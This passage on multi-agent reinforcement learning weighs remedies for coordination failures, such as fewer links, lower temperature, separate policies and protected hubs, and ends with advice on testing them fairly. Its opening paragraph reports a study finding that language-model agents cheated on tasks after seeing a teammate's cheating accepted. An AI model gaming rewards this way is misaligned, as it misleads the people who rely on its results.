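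An agent's behavior can depend as much on what it sees other agents do as on its own dispositions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that language-model agents that rarely cheated alone often cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted, although their weights had not changed. One model never cheated in that situation, so the outcome depended on both the agent and what it had seen.

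### Choosing a change

Each of the obvious remedies has a side effect that can be worse than the original failure:

| Change | Failure it can cure | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer links | Behaviour that never settles, when interests conflict and payoffs add up | Agreement becomes harder |
| Less randomness | No agreement | The group can get stuck on a worse option |
| Separate policies | Agents that need different roles all act alike | Agents that need to match may no longer do so |
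| Protected hubs | A few agents overturn a good convention | A bad convention may become harder to leave |

Lowering the temperature is usually easiest, because it means changing one number. The designer should then start some runs with most agents on one option and others with most agents on the other, to see whether the group can still leave the worse one. The designer should also occasionally force agents to try their neglected actions and compare the rewards with the stored values, which may be badly out of date.

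Removing links is risky in a coordination game. On a random network with summed payoffs, going from four neighbours to three lowers the threshold temperature from 1.44 to 0.91, so agents at T = 1 would lose their convention. Detecting this loss requires measuring the level of agreement as well as whether behaviour has settled, because a population of agents choosing at random can also look stable.

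Giving agents separate policies can sharply reduce coordination, as in the matching game of Tessera and colleagues, or cooperation, as in the grouped populations of Weng and Lee. But each neural network then also learns from fewer agents' experience, so a fair comparison trains the shared-policy and separate-policy versions on the same contact network, gives every neural network the same amount of experience in at least one set of runs, and judges both versions by the same standard of success.

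A designer should guard hubs against takeover but leave them free to change their choices. Passaro and colleagues found that a few hubs that always keep using the same word can overturn a convention, so freezing the hubs would create the minority that the protection was meant to prevent. After protecting the hubs, the designer should search again for the smallest group that can overturn the convention, because an attacker will turn to the next-best-connected agents.

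The final test of the change that looks best needs new seeds, because a designer who tests ten useless changes at the usual 5% significance level has a 40% chance of finding at least one that seems to work.
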